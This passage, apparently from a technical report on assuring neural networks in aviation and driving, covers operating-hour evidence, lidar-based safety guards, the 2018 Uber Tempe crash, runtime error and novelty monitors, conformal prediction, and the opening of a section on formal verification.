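| Level | Allowed probability of the failure, per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
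|---|---|---|---|
| DAL D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| DAL C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| DAL B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| DAL A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The present limit on criticality is roughly the level above which operating experience cannot confirm safety within a reasonable time. The operating hours would also have to come from the function in question, with one version of the network, so five weeks of good altitude suggestions would not count as evidence for a landing system.

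Manufacturers could collect relevant operating hours before a network is approved for use. A landing network could run on airliners with no control over the aircraft, while engineers compare its position estimates with those of the airport's radio landing guidance. At three landings a day, the same 1,000 aircraft would supply about 1.1 million comparisons a year. A year without a dangerous error would support a claim that such errors occur at most about three times per million landings. The evidence would be weakest for airports without radio guidance, where a camera-based system would be most useful.

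Applicants would also have to show that they had tested the whole operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that applicants must give evidence of no safety gaps, and that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, called hypercubes, and checking the data and the model's stability in each. If the cruise-level adviser had six inputs and engineers divided each into ten ranges, they would have a million boxes, which a computer can check. With 20 inputs, they would have 10²⁰. For a camera, engineers would have to divide the domain by conditions they can describe, such as fog, sun angle and runway markings, so the boxes would not cover conditions that nobody had thought of.

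A reasonable case for admitting learned components at DAL B would need several systems in service at DAL C, including some that do perception no pilot checks. Their makers would have to predict the error rates before release, and independent records would have to show that the predictions held, including after retraining. Regulators would then have a reason to believe the predicted error rate for a DAL B function, which they cannot wait ten years to verify.

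For DAL A, even a perfect record of this kind would leave most of the required assurance undemonstrated. An applicant would need to supply the rest with a mathematical proof about the network or with an assured guard, which might let the network itself stay at DAL C.

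## Can a guard detect hazards without machine learning?

An assured guard can make up for an unproven network only if it detects hazards independently, because a guard that relies on the network's world model inherits that model's errors. A guard with its own sensors and conventional software avoids those errors, but it perceives much less and can often do little except brake. Engineers who think such a guard perceives enough would rely on it, while others would assure the network itself.

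Conventional software can often detect a solid object in the road, but it has much more difficulty determining whether the object will be a hazard. A guard that cannot determine this brakes too late or too often.

### A fenced drone and a car in city traffic

Keeping a drone inside a fixed block of airspace is one of the clearest cases for a conventional guard, because satellite navigation supplies the position and velocity it needs. Suppose the drone flies straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second. If it can turn with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², its turning radius is 80 metres. If the turn starts one second after the guard commands it, and the measured position may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the guard must command the turn at least 105 metres from the boundary. Engineers can check each of these figures separately. They also need a plan for losing the satellite signal, such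 as landing at once.

A car in a city has no boundary of this kind, because the places it must avoid keep moving. It also faces many more kinds of hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and a guard against forward collisions covers only some of these categories. They add that a driverless car may fail in ways that human drivers do not.

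### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was going about 43 miles an hour. The official account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its timeline, which Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce in part, starts 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

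| Seconds before impact | Classification | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown (lidar) | Plans to steer around an object it treats as stationary |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Drops that plan and holds back its braking |
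| 0.2 | | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gently |

The changing labels were so harmful because a program needs an object's positions over time to predict where it is going. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, says Uber's software reset its tracking whenever the classification changed. The software therefore kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking steadily towards the car's path. KPBS (2019) reported that the system also did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian.

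Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second while checking that the hazard was real. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. The test car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled that system when the computer was driving. Company officials said the Volvo system was not compatible with Uber's own, according to Streetsblog USA.

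Fortune (2019) reported that the human operator, the last safeguard, was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

A simple guard might have prevented this death. At 43 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² stops in about 25 metres, so it would have had to start braking about 1.3 seconds before the impact to stop in time. The lidar had detected something solid long before then. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

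Timing would still have been difficult for a guard that could not predict her path. She was only partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, so a guard that waited for objects to enter the lane would have had about a fifth of a second to act. A guard that braked for objects in the next lane would have had more time, but it would also have braked for a lot of ordinary traffic. Frequent false alarms would give a company a reason to suppress the guard's braking, as Uber did with its own system's braking.

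### A lidar guard with calculable limits

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a guard that detects obstacles without machine learning. The paper reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control, including the one in Tempe. In the other three, the car failed to detect a large object in its path: a truck, a semi-trailer and a roadside crash cushion.

The design starts from the minimum information a guard needs, which is an object's distance and the part of the road it blocks. The guard does not have to distinguish a van from a cow, because the car must not hit either. Height matters only if the object is high enough to drive under. Underestimating the distance makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the design limits how large an overestimate may be.

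The guard uses a published algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, and at each angle of rotation it measures one column of distances. The guard then works as follows:

1. It starts with the lowest point in the column, which it assumes to be on the road.
2. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and on the back of a car it is close to 90 degrees.
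3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, the point belongs to an obstacle.
4. The guard compares the obstacles it has found with the network's list.
5. If the network has missed one, and the car could hit it before stopping, the guard applies the brakes.

This method allows a short proof. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope rises from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. The beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle further away must be taller for two of them to hit it. If a single beam hits it, detection depends on the angle. Bansal and colleagues simplify the resulting limit to a straight line:

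*height* ≥ *a* × *distance* + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For the main lidar in Waymo's public data set, the exact limit stays below half a metre out to 75 metres. Most pedestrians are well above that, but a person lying in the road might not be at long range.

If a regulator sets the lowest obstacle that a car must detect, engineers can use the line to find the distance at which the guard is certain to detect it. Subtracting a small safety margin leaves the distance *D* available for stopping. With braking of *a*ₘ and a computing delay of *L*, the highest safe speed is

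*v* = √[(*a*ₘ*L*)² + 2*a*ₘ*D*] − *a*ₘ*L*

In their simulations, Bansal and colleagues assume braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds, a margin of 10 centimetres and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, representing the back of a saloon car. This gives a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second, which implies that detection is certain only within about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. The other rows apply the same formula to worse conditions, using their estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

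| Conditions | Certain detection | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, braking at 7.5 m/s² | 21 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Clear air, wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 21 m | 12.9 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Haze, braking at 7.5 m/s² | 10 m | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |
| Dense fog | none | none |

In dense fog the lidar's range falls to one metre, but its lowest beam first reaches the road 3.9 metres away. The guard then has no point on the road to start from, so it cannot guarantee anything.

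The assumed delay is also optimistic. In the timing tests, the guard's two stages took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds, nearly five times the assumed total. A delay of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. For an approaching or crossing obstacle, the guard still brakes if it calculates a risk of collision, but there may not be enough distance to stop. The proof also assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns a usable signal. Rain, dust and smoke can break this assumption, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.

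The guard also counts an obstacle as a failure only if it is missing from the network's list. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The guard brakes if the network has missed the deer, but stops intervening once the network detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. They defend this because hitting the deer may be safer than the alternatives, and the guard cannot determine whether it is.

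The Tempe crash shows how much this rule excludes. The timeline shows that the software registered some object for most of the last five seconds before the crash but predicted its motion wrongly. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless count the crash as a failure to detect an obstacle, because they say the changing classifications led the software to ignore the pedestrian. If the registered object had counted as a detection, their guard would have left the planner in control. A guard that braked for anything solid within stopping distance would have done better in Tempe, though it would also override the planner more often.

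### Tests on recorded roads and in simulation

The team tested the lidar detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counted separately in each frame, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the main lidar and posed a risk of collision. In an automatic comparison, the detector handled 7,402 of these correctly, leaving 163 possible misses.

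The researchers then inspected those 163 by hand. In 153 cases they judged that the label was too large or in the wrong place. The other ten cases all showed one vehicle in successive frames, which the software had detected but split into two boxes. The researchers concluded that the detector had missed nothing.

This is good evidence that the geometry works on real roads, but it does not establish a very low miss rate. The developers judged their own detector's doubtful cases, and the 7,565 obstacles include many views of the same objects in only 16 scenes. The tests also don't cover bad weather, and the results don't include a false-alarm rate. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), the team's earlier paper on the same test, leaves reducing false alarms and handling bad weather to future work. The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the road. The full program also filters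 out noise, which could in principle remove a real obstacle.

In simulation, the team placed a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 5 to 40 metres per second, and deleted the vehicle from the network's output. The guarded car did as well as one that braked fully from the first moment when it was below the calculated speed limit, but had more collisions above it. The guard also braked for false detections when the obstacle was in the next lane, although this barely affected the car's speed.

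### Letting the guard use the network's lane detection

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues mainly address needless braking for objects in the next lane. Their lidar guard cannot locate the lanes, so they let it use the network's lane markings, which are usually right. They also work out when this preserves the guard's guarantee.

They draw the driving software as a diagram in which arrows show which parts depend on which. The guarantee concerns failures of the network's obstacle detector, so the rule for any other output depends on its relation to that detector:

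- *Independent outputs.* The guard may use these if no arrows lead from them to the obstacle detector or back. The team puts lane detection in this group.
- *Upstream outputs.* The guard may not use anything on which the obstacle detector itself depends, such as learned software that cleans up the sensor data, because one error could then mislead both.
- *Downstream outputs.* These depend on the obstacle detector, as the planned route does. Feeding them back to the guard would create a loop that the analysis does not cover, so the team excludes them for now.

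When the guard has lane information, it brakes hard for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

If the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works, the car is as safe as before. If both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error makes the car act unsafely, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the guard. When both errors are present, the chance of an unsafe action is

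- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ without a guard;
- *f*₁ with the original guard;
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the guard that uses lane information.

If all three chances are 50%, these come to 75%, 50% and 62.5%. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because neither guard guarantees safety when lane detection fails. They compare assuming that lane detection is correct to the usual assumption that the brakes work.

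That comparison favors the network too much, because engineers can assure brakes by conventional methods, while the lanes in this design come from a learned component. The definition of independence is also weak. It requires only that neither output feeds into the other, so both could still fail at the same time. In the team's experiments, the same driving network produced both outputs. Low sun could also hide a lane marking and a pedestrian at once. As with redundant channels, someone would have to measure how often the two fail together.

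In simulation, adding lane information to the guard raised the number of completed routes from one in ten to seven in ten when the car had to pass an undetected obstacle in a neighbouring lane. There were no collisions with either guard. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a guard, and both guards stopped it every time. With only ten runs, the true completion rate of the guard with lane information could be between about 35% and 93%. All the obstacles were stationary, and the tests took place in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic.

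The team also added a link in the other direction, from the guard to the planner. When the guard finds an obstacle that the network has missed, it sends the position to the planner, checks the revised route and brakes only if that route is still unsafe. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with this link. The driving network in the main experiments could not accept such corrections, so the team has not yet tested the two links together.

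### Automatic emergency braking as a guard

Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars already have, is a guard of this general type. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some self-driving cars use a similar system as a backup.

Automatic emergency braking has a good record for a driver's aid. The IIHS found that it roughly halves front-to-rear crashes and that versions that detect pedestrians are associated with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, though these showed no clear benefit on unlit roads at night. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

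A guard that prevents a quarter of pedestrian crashes is well worth fitting to a car with a human driver, but it would be far too weak as the main safety argument for a network with no human driver as backup. These figures also don't measure how well a guard would work without machine learning, because many of the systems use a network to recognise pedestrians, as SMIRK does. Simple radar systems have often ignored stationary objects at high speed, because a stopped car is easily confused with a bridge or a metal sign on radar.

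The US rule FMVSS 127, which NHTSA finalised in 2024, makes automatic emergency braking compulsory on passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. As issued, it requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and to brake for pedestrians by day and night. An association of car makers challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

The rule includes two tests for false activation, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. Passing them shows that the car tolerates two known causes of false alarms, but not how often it brakes needlessly in ordinary driving. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of needless emergency braking. These figures can't be turned into a rate per mile either, because many drivers never complain and some who do may have missed a real hazard.

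### Guards for narrow operating domains

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term micro-ODD, from "operational design domain", for the conditions that each of their specialised backup guards would cover. Designers would set the limits of each micro-ODD according to what its guard can detect, so a micro-ODD need not match a familiar category such as "motorway".

The speed limits calculated for the lidar guard suggest how a car could use different guards in different weather. One guard could allow 64 kilometres an hour in clear, dry air, while another would limit the car to 44 in haze. In dense fog, the car would need a different sensor or would have to stop. Engineers could then check the claim about each guard, and the car would not have to drive slowly in clear weather just because fog is possible.

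The weak point is the detector that chooses the guard. Suppose the right guard catches 99% of hazards and the wrong one only 50%. If the detector picks the wrong guard for 2% of hazards, the share of hazards the car misses rises from 1% to almost 2%. An assured detector is plausible for conditions such as visibility and road wetness, but less so for "light traffic with no one about to cross", because a pedestrian's intentions are harder to measure.

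Bloomfield and Rushby also argue for fewer guards. A car may get into danger in countless ways, but in the last second it can do little except brake or swerve, so a guard may not need to know how the danger arose. This makes the response easier to choose, but the guard still has to detect the danger early enough for braking or swerving to work.

### Two numbers for a given machine

Whether a conventional guard is good enough for a machine depends on what share of hazards it catches in time and how often it intervenes needlessly. Engineers can largely calculate both for the fenced drone, but they have to measure them for a city car.

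Suppose a network misses a hazard once in a million miles, each miss would cause a crash, and the guard catches 90% of these misses in time. The guard then prevents 0.9 crashes per million miles. If it also brakes hard needlessly once in 10,000 miles, and one in 100 of these stops leads to a rear-end crash, it causes one crash per million miles. Rear-end crashes are usually less severe than hitting a pedestrian, so the guard might still save lives, but few operators would keep it switched on. If it braked needlessly only once in 100,000 miles, it would prevent nine crashes for each one it caused.

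The guard's catch rate has to be measured on hazards that the network misses, because those may be harder than average for the guard too. Showing that the guard catches at least 99% of them would take about 300 successes in a row. If the network misses one hazard per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles to encounter that many misses, so developers will have to create most of them by staging hazards or deleting real objects from the network's output.

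Needless interventions are much easier to count. Developers can run the guard on ordinary journeys without connecting it to the brakes and check each time it would have acted. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 300,000 miles in a month. If no needless stops occurred, that would be enough to support a claim of at most one per 100,000 miles. Developers have to measure hazards caught and needless stops at the same settings, because a guard that brakes on weaker evidence will catch more hazards but also make more needless stops.

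## Can a system recognise inputs its network cannot handle?

Many designs include a detector that checks for inputs the network cannot handle and, when it finds one, hands control to a fallback controller. When SMIRK's anomaly detector flags an input, it leaves the braking to the driver. A detector that the system relies on in this way is part of the safety function and needs its own assurance, because if it misses an input that the network gets wrong, the system acts on the wrong answer.

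### Three conditions to detect

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three conditions that engineers often confuse. Its example is a network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft.

- *Departure from the operating domain.* The aircraft approaches at an angle, or in weather, for which nobody designed the system.
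- *Unfamiliar input.* The conditions are permitted, but the image differs from the training data. Researchers call the search for such images out-of-distribution detection.
- *Wrong output.* The network marks the wrong part of the image, for whatever reason.

Only a wrong output is dangerous in itself, and the other two conditions are imperfect signs of it. A network can handle an unfamiliar input well, as when SMIRK's pedestrian detector found the construction worker whom the anomaly detector then rejected. It can also fail on a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows a network that mislabels an ordinary photograph of a frog from its standard test set but correctly labels a cat in a heavily overexposed photograph.

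There is also no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened their test images in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but there was no clear point at which the images became unfamiliar. Testers can more easily tell whether an output is wrong, because they can compare it with the label.

A system can easily detect that it has left its operating domain if a conventional sensor measures the relevant condition, such as position or altitude. Fog and rain are harder to detect, and the National Academies point out that if the system uses learned vision to check for them, the check will make errors too.

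### Scores that can trigger an alarm

Most detectors calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They differ mainly in what they calculate the score from.

One source is distance from the training data. The inner layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers run the training images through the network and calculate, for each class, the average features μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features spread and vary together. For a new image with features *z*, the Mahalanobis distance from that class is

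*D* = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the class average. If the feature averages 10 for pedestrians, with a standard deviation of 2, an image that scores 16 is at a distance of 3 from that class. The detector raises an alarm if even the nearest class is too far away. A simpler method, Outside-the-Box, records the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects any input whose features fall outside them.

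A second network, called an autoencoder, compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train it only on familiar images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the average difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. SMIRK's anomaly detector works this way.

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, for example from different starting weights. If five networks place a pedestrian between 19 and 21 metres away, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. If their estimates range from 12 to 35 metres, at least some are wrong. But the tests of diverse networks showed that networks often make the same mistake, which comparing their estimates would not reveal.

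The cheapest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier usually turns its raw scores *z*ᵢ into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

With *T* = 1, raw scores of 6 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian" give a confidence of 99.3%. Networks are often overconfident, so engineers calibrate them by adjusting *T* until the confidence matches the share of correct answers on separate test images. Raising *T* to 2.5 lowers the confidence in this example to 88%. Calibration describes groups of images, so it does not identify which individual answers are wrong. Among 1,000 answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 99%, about ten are wrong.

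### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or range of answers, and guarantees how often it will contain the right one. Suppose a network estimates how far away a pedestrian is, and engineers want a range that contains the true distance at least 99% of the time. They proceed as follows:

1. They set aside *n* labelled examples that the network did not train on.
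2. They measure the size of the network's error on each.
3. They choose the share α of ranges that may be wrong, here 1%.
4. They sort the errors and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 examples, this is the 990th smallest.
5. If that error is 40 centimetres, the system reports every new distance as the network's estimate plus or minus 40 centimetres.

If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the 990 smallest is at least 99%. This holds however the network works, which is why the method appeals to safety engineers. For a classifier, the method gives a set of labels, and the system can hand over when the set contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Dario and colleagues cite applications to railway signals and runways.

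The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples, including the new one, is equally likely. Independent images from one unchanging source meet this assumption, but images from a winter road do not if engineers collected the calibration examples in summer. The guarantee therefore does not hold under distribution shift, which is when a warning would be most useful. The National Academies say that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data must match deployment conditions as closely as possible.

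The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, the range could be wrong for every one of them and still be right 99% of the time.

### 1,800 false alarms an hour

Engineers also have to choose a threshold for the alarm. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers commonly set it so that the detector accepts 95% of the network's correct outputs and rejects the other 5%. With a camera that takes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, the detector would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour if nearly all the network's outputs were correct.

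Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. If the network is wrong on one image in 1,000 and the detector catches 90% of those errors, about 32 alarms an hour are genuine, fewer than 2% of the total.

Engineers can filter the alarms by having the system act only after several in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about four times an hour, and five in a row about once in 90 hours. But false alarms, like misses, tend to come in runs. If each run lasted two seconds, there would be 90 runs an hour, and all would pass a five-image filter. The filter also delays the response, since five images take half a second, in which a car at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres.

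A better threshold is hard to find without knowing what the system will meet. Dang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of data set, network and monitor against nine threats, including blurred images, new kinds of object and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when set using examples of the threat being tested. Without those examples, performance was significantly worse, and adding examples of the other eight threats did not make up for it. A manufacturer that had examples of the threat would normally train the network on them anyway.

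### A perfect novelty detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues measured how far detecting unfamiliar inputs falls short of detecting errors. They took three collections of small images, of subjects such as animals, vehicles and house numbers, and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three altered images and three deliberate attacks. They tested each pairing on two networks, making 54 tests.

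They then simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. In most of the tests with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered images and attacks. The percentages will differ for a car or an aircraft, but even a perfect detector will miss some errors if the network errs on familiar inputs.

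Which monitor looks best also depends on what the monitors are meant to detect. Among six real monitors, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images. A developer who chose from the usual novelty benchmarks could therefore pick one that misses more errors.

### Results for landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested one simple monitor for each of the three conditions on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had been used to train the network. The operating-domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. The unfamiliar-input monitor checked four properties of the image, such as brightness, against the training data. The wrong-output monitor was a version of Outside-the-Box.

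The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, under a strict rule for how closely it had to outline the runway. Figures in the table are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught at random |
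|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Wrong output | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. The wrong-output monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as chance would. The other two were barely better than chance, partly because the network handled many images that were unfamiliar or outside the operating domain. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

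The tests also included images altered with noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness. With even the lightest noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected almost every image, so it caught all the errors but left the aircraft without the function. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on about 39% of all images, and the same monitor caught the error in only 6% of all images. With severe noise, the network was wrong on nearly 82% of all images, and the wrong-output monitor caught the error in less than 5% of all images. The wrong-output monitor uses features from inside the network, which the noise also disturbs.

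### Results for driving

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports much better figures from a driving simulator. Its monitor checks a written rule that the network must detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so the false-alarm rate in such runs is at most about 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

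However, Yang and Wang counted a failure when the network broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so the catch rate is weak evidence about other errors. In both missed cases, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose another rule forbidding the network from labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the correct label, which a car on the road lacks. The monitor is more convincing when a pedestrian it was already tracking disappears from the output, as happened when low sun blinded the camera for 12 images.

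*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines driving networks that write out their reasoning before they plan a path, and checks whether the plan matches the reasoning. For comparison, it tests existing safety monitors that do not use the reasoning, including one based on reconstruction error. The test set had 100 cases, nine of them unsafe, and each monitor flagged between zero and four of the unsafe cases. With so few unsafe cases, even the best result is compatible with a true catch rate from 14% to 79%.

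### The connected dependability cage

Few designs of this kind have reached a real vehicle. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes one for a self-driving parcel vehicle. The original dependability cage has a "qualitative" monitor, which checks whether the vehicle is obeying its safety requirements, and a "quantitative" monitor, which checks whether the current situation resembles those that engineers tested. The connected version adds a remote operator, who can see the sensor data and take control.

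The qualitative monitor calculates a zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle, and orders an emergency stop if lidar detects an obstacle inside that zone. It also measures the sharpness of the camera images and stops the vehicle if they are too blurred, for example because leaves cover the lens. Only a human driver, on board or remote, can release the brakes afterwards.

The team tested the system on a model car and then on a full-size vehicle at a test track in Braunschweig. They drove the vehicle towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 kilometres an hour, and adjusted the settings until it stopped at least 1 metre short. With noise filtering, the vehicle completed several laps without a needless stop. They tested the camera check by holding a cloth in front of the lens.

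These trials show that the conventional parts work at low speed. They provide no evidence about whether the system can recognise unfamiliar situations, because the project did not build the quantitative monitor. Aniculaesei and colleagues leave the monitor, moving obstacles and a numerical evaluation to future work.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

The National Academies describe a paradox in testing novelty detectors. Developers need novel inputs to test a detector, but once they have some, they will usually want to train the network on them. The best they can do is hold some back and measure how many the detector finds. That result applies to future novelties only if the held-back inputs are representative, which nobody can check before deployment. The National Academies find the same problem with detectors of the operating domain, although independent teams can reduce the risk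 there by each collecting their own test data.

They also explain how a detector can miss a novel input. A network learns only the features that its training task requires. If every pedestrian in the training images stood upright, the network may have no feature that represents posture. A person lying in the road could then produce much the same features as a familiar object, so the distance from the training data would be small.

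Better features would not remove the problem entirely. A useful detector has to accept many images that were not in the training set, and nothing in the training data can rule out a future source of dangerous images that all fall within the accepted range. Sometimes the image itself lacks the necessary information. In thick fog, a camera may produce the same grey picture whether or not a pedestrian is there. For any detector that has to separate two kinds of input,

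false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ overlap

where the overlap is the share of probability that the two kinds have in common. If it is 10%, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate must miss at least 9% of the cases it should catch.

### What a safety case may claim

Defenders of these detectors reply that a detector that misses some errors still lowers risk. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend safety monitors for this reason, to reduce how much trust must be placed in a learned component. If a network makes dangerous errors at a rate *f*, the detector catches a share *c* of them, and the fallback recovers from a share *r* of those, the remaining rate is *f*(1 − *cr*). A detector that catches half the errors, with a fallback that always works, halves the rate.

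The reply is right, provided that the false alarms do not cause more harm than the detector prevents. Whether they do depends largely on how the system responds to an alarm. Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, suggests that a system could delay a decision until it is confident enough, which on an empty road does much less harm than an emergency stop. But halving the rate is a modest gain in safety engineering, where each step between SILs is a factor of ten. A detector would need a *cr* of at least 90% to gain one step, far above what the landing monitors achieved.

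In a safety case, engineers can make their firmest claims about operating-domain monitors that apply written rules to data from conventional sensors. They can verify such a monitor like any other software and claim, for instance, that the system hands over control within a second of the aircraft leaving the permitted approach. That claim does not cover errors the network makes while the aircraft is still within the approach.

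In a safety case, developers should claim a catch rate for a learned detector only in named conditions, and should measure it on the network's actual errors. For example, they might claim that in rain at dusk, the detector catches at least 90% of the pedestrians the network misses, with no more than one false alarm in ten hours. If the detector caught every one of about 30 such misses, from independent encounters, that would support the 90% figure at 95% confidence. Developers should give the detector no numerical credit for conditions nobody has named, because no test before release can measure its catch rate in them.

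Operating the system can supply some of the missing evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that detection can trigger retraining of both the network and its detector, and a revision of the safety case. It also calls for detecting shifts across many inputs as well as single unusual ones. For instance, counts of wheelchairs across a fleet could show that its vehicles were meeting more of them around a hospital. But errors the detector misses go unrecorded, so the manufacturer also has to check a random sample of the journeys on which it raised no alarm.

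## How much can be proved about a neural network?

Tests before release and spot checks in service cover only the inputs examined. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input within a stated range. Engineers define a property by specifying a region of inputs and the set of outputs allowed for them. A program called a verifier then looks for an input that breaks the property. It may find one (a counterexample), prove that none exists, or run out of time.

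For a network that controls a car's speed, one property to prove might be that the network commands braking whenever an obstacle is less than 10 metres away and the car is travelling at 10 to 20 metres per second. A proof would cover all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and distance in these ranges, which no set of tests could do.

### Interval bounds and case splitting

The simplest method of proof sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, and two units each compute ReLU(2*x* − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Then 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. If the network subtracts one output from the other, the result is always 0 because both units compute the same thing, but this method only shows that it lies between −1 and 1.

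The interval is correct but loose because it is computed from each unit's range separately, ignoring that both units depend on the same *x*. A loose bound can leave a true property unproved, such as the claim that this difference never exceeds 0.1, though it cannot make a false property look true. The looseness tends to grow from layer to layer.

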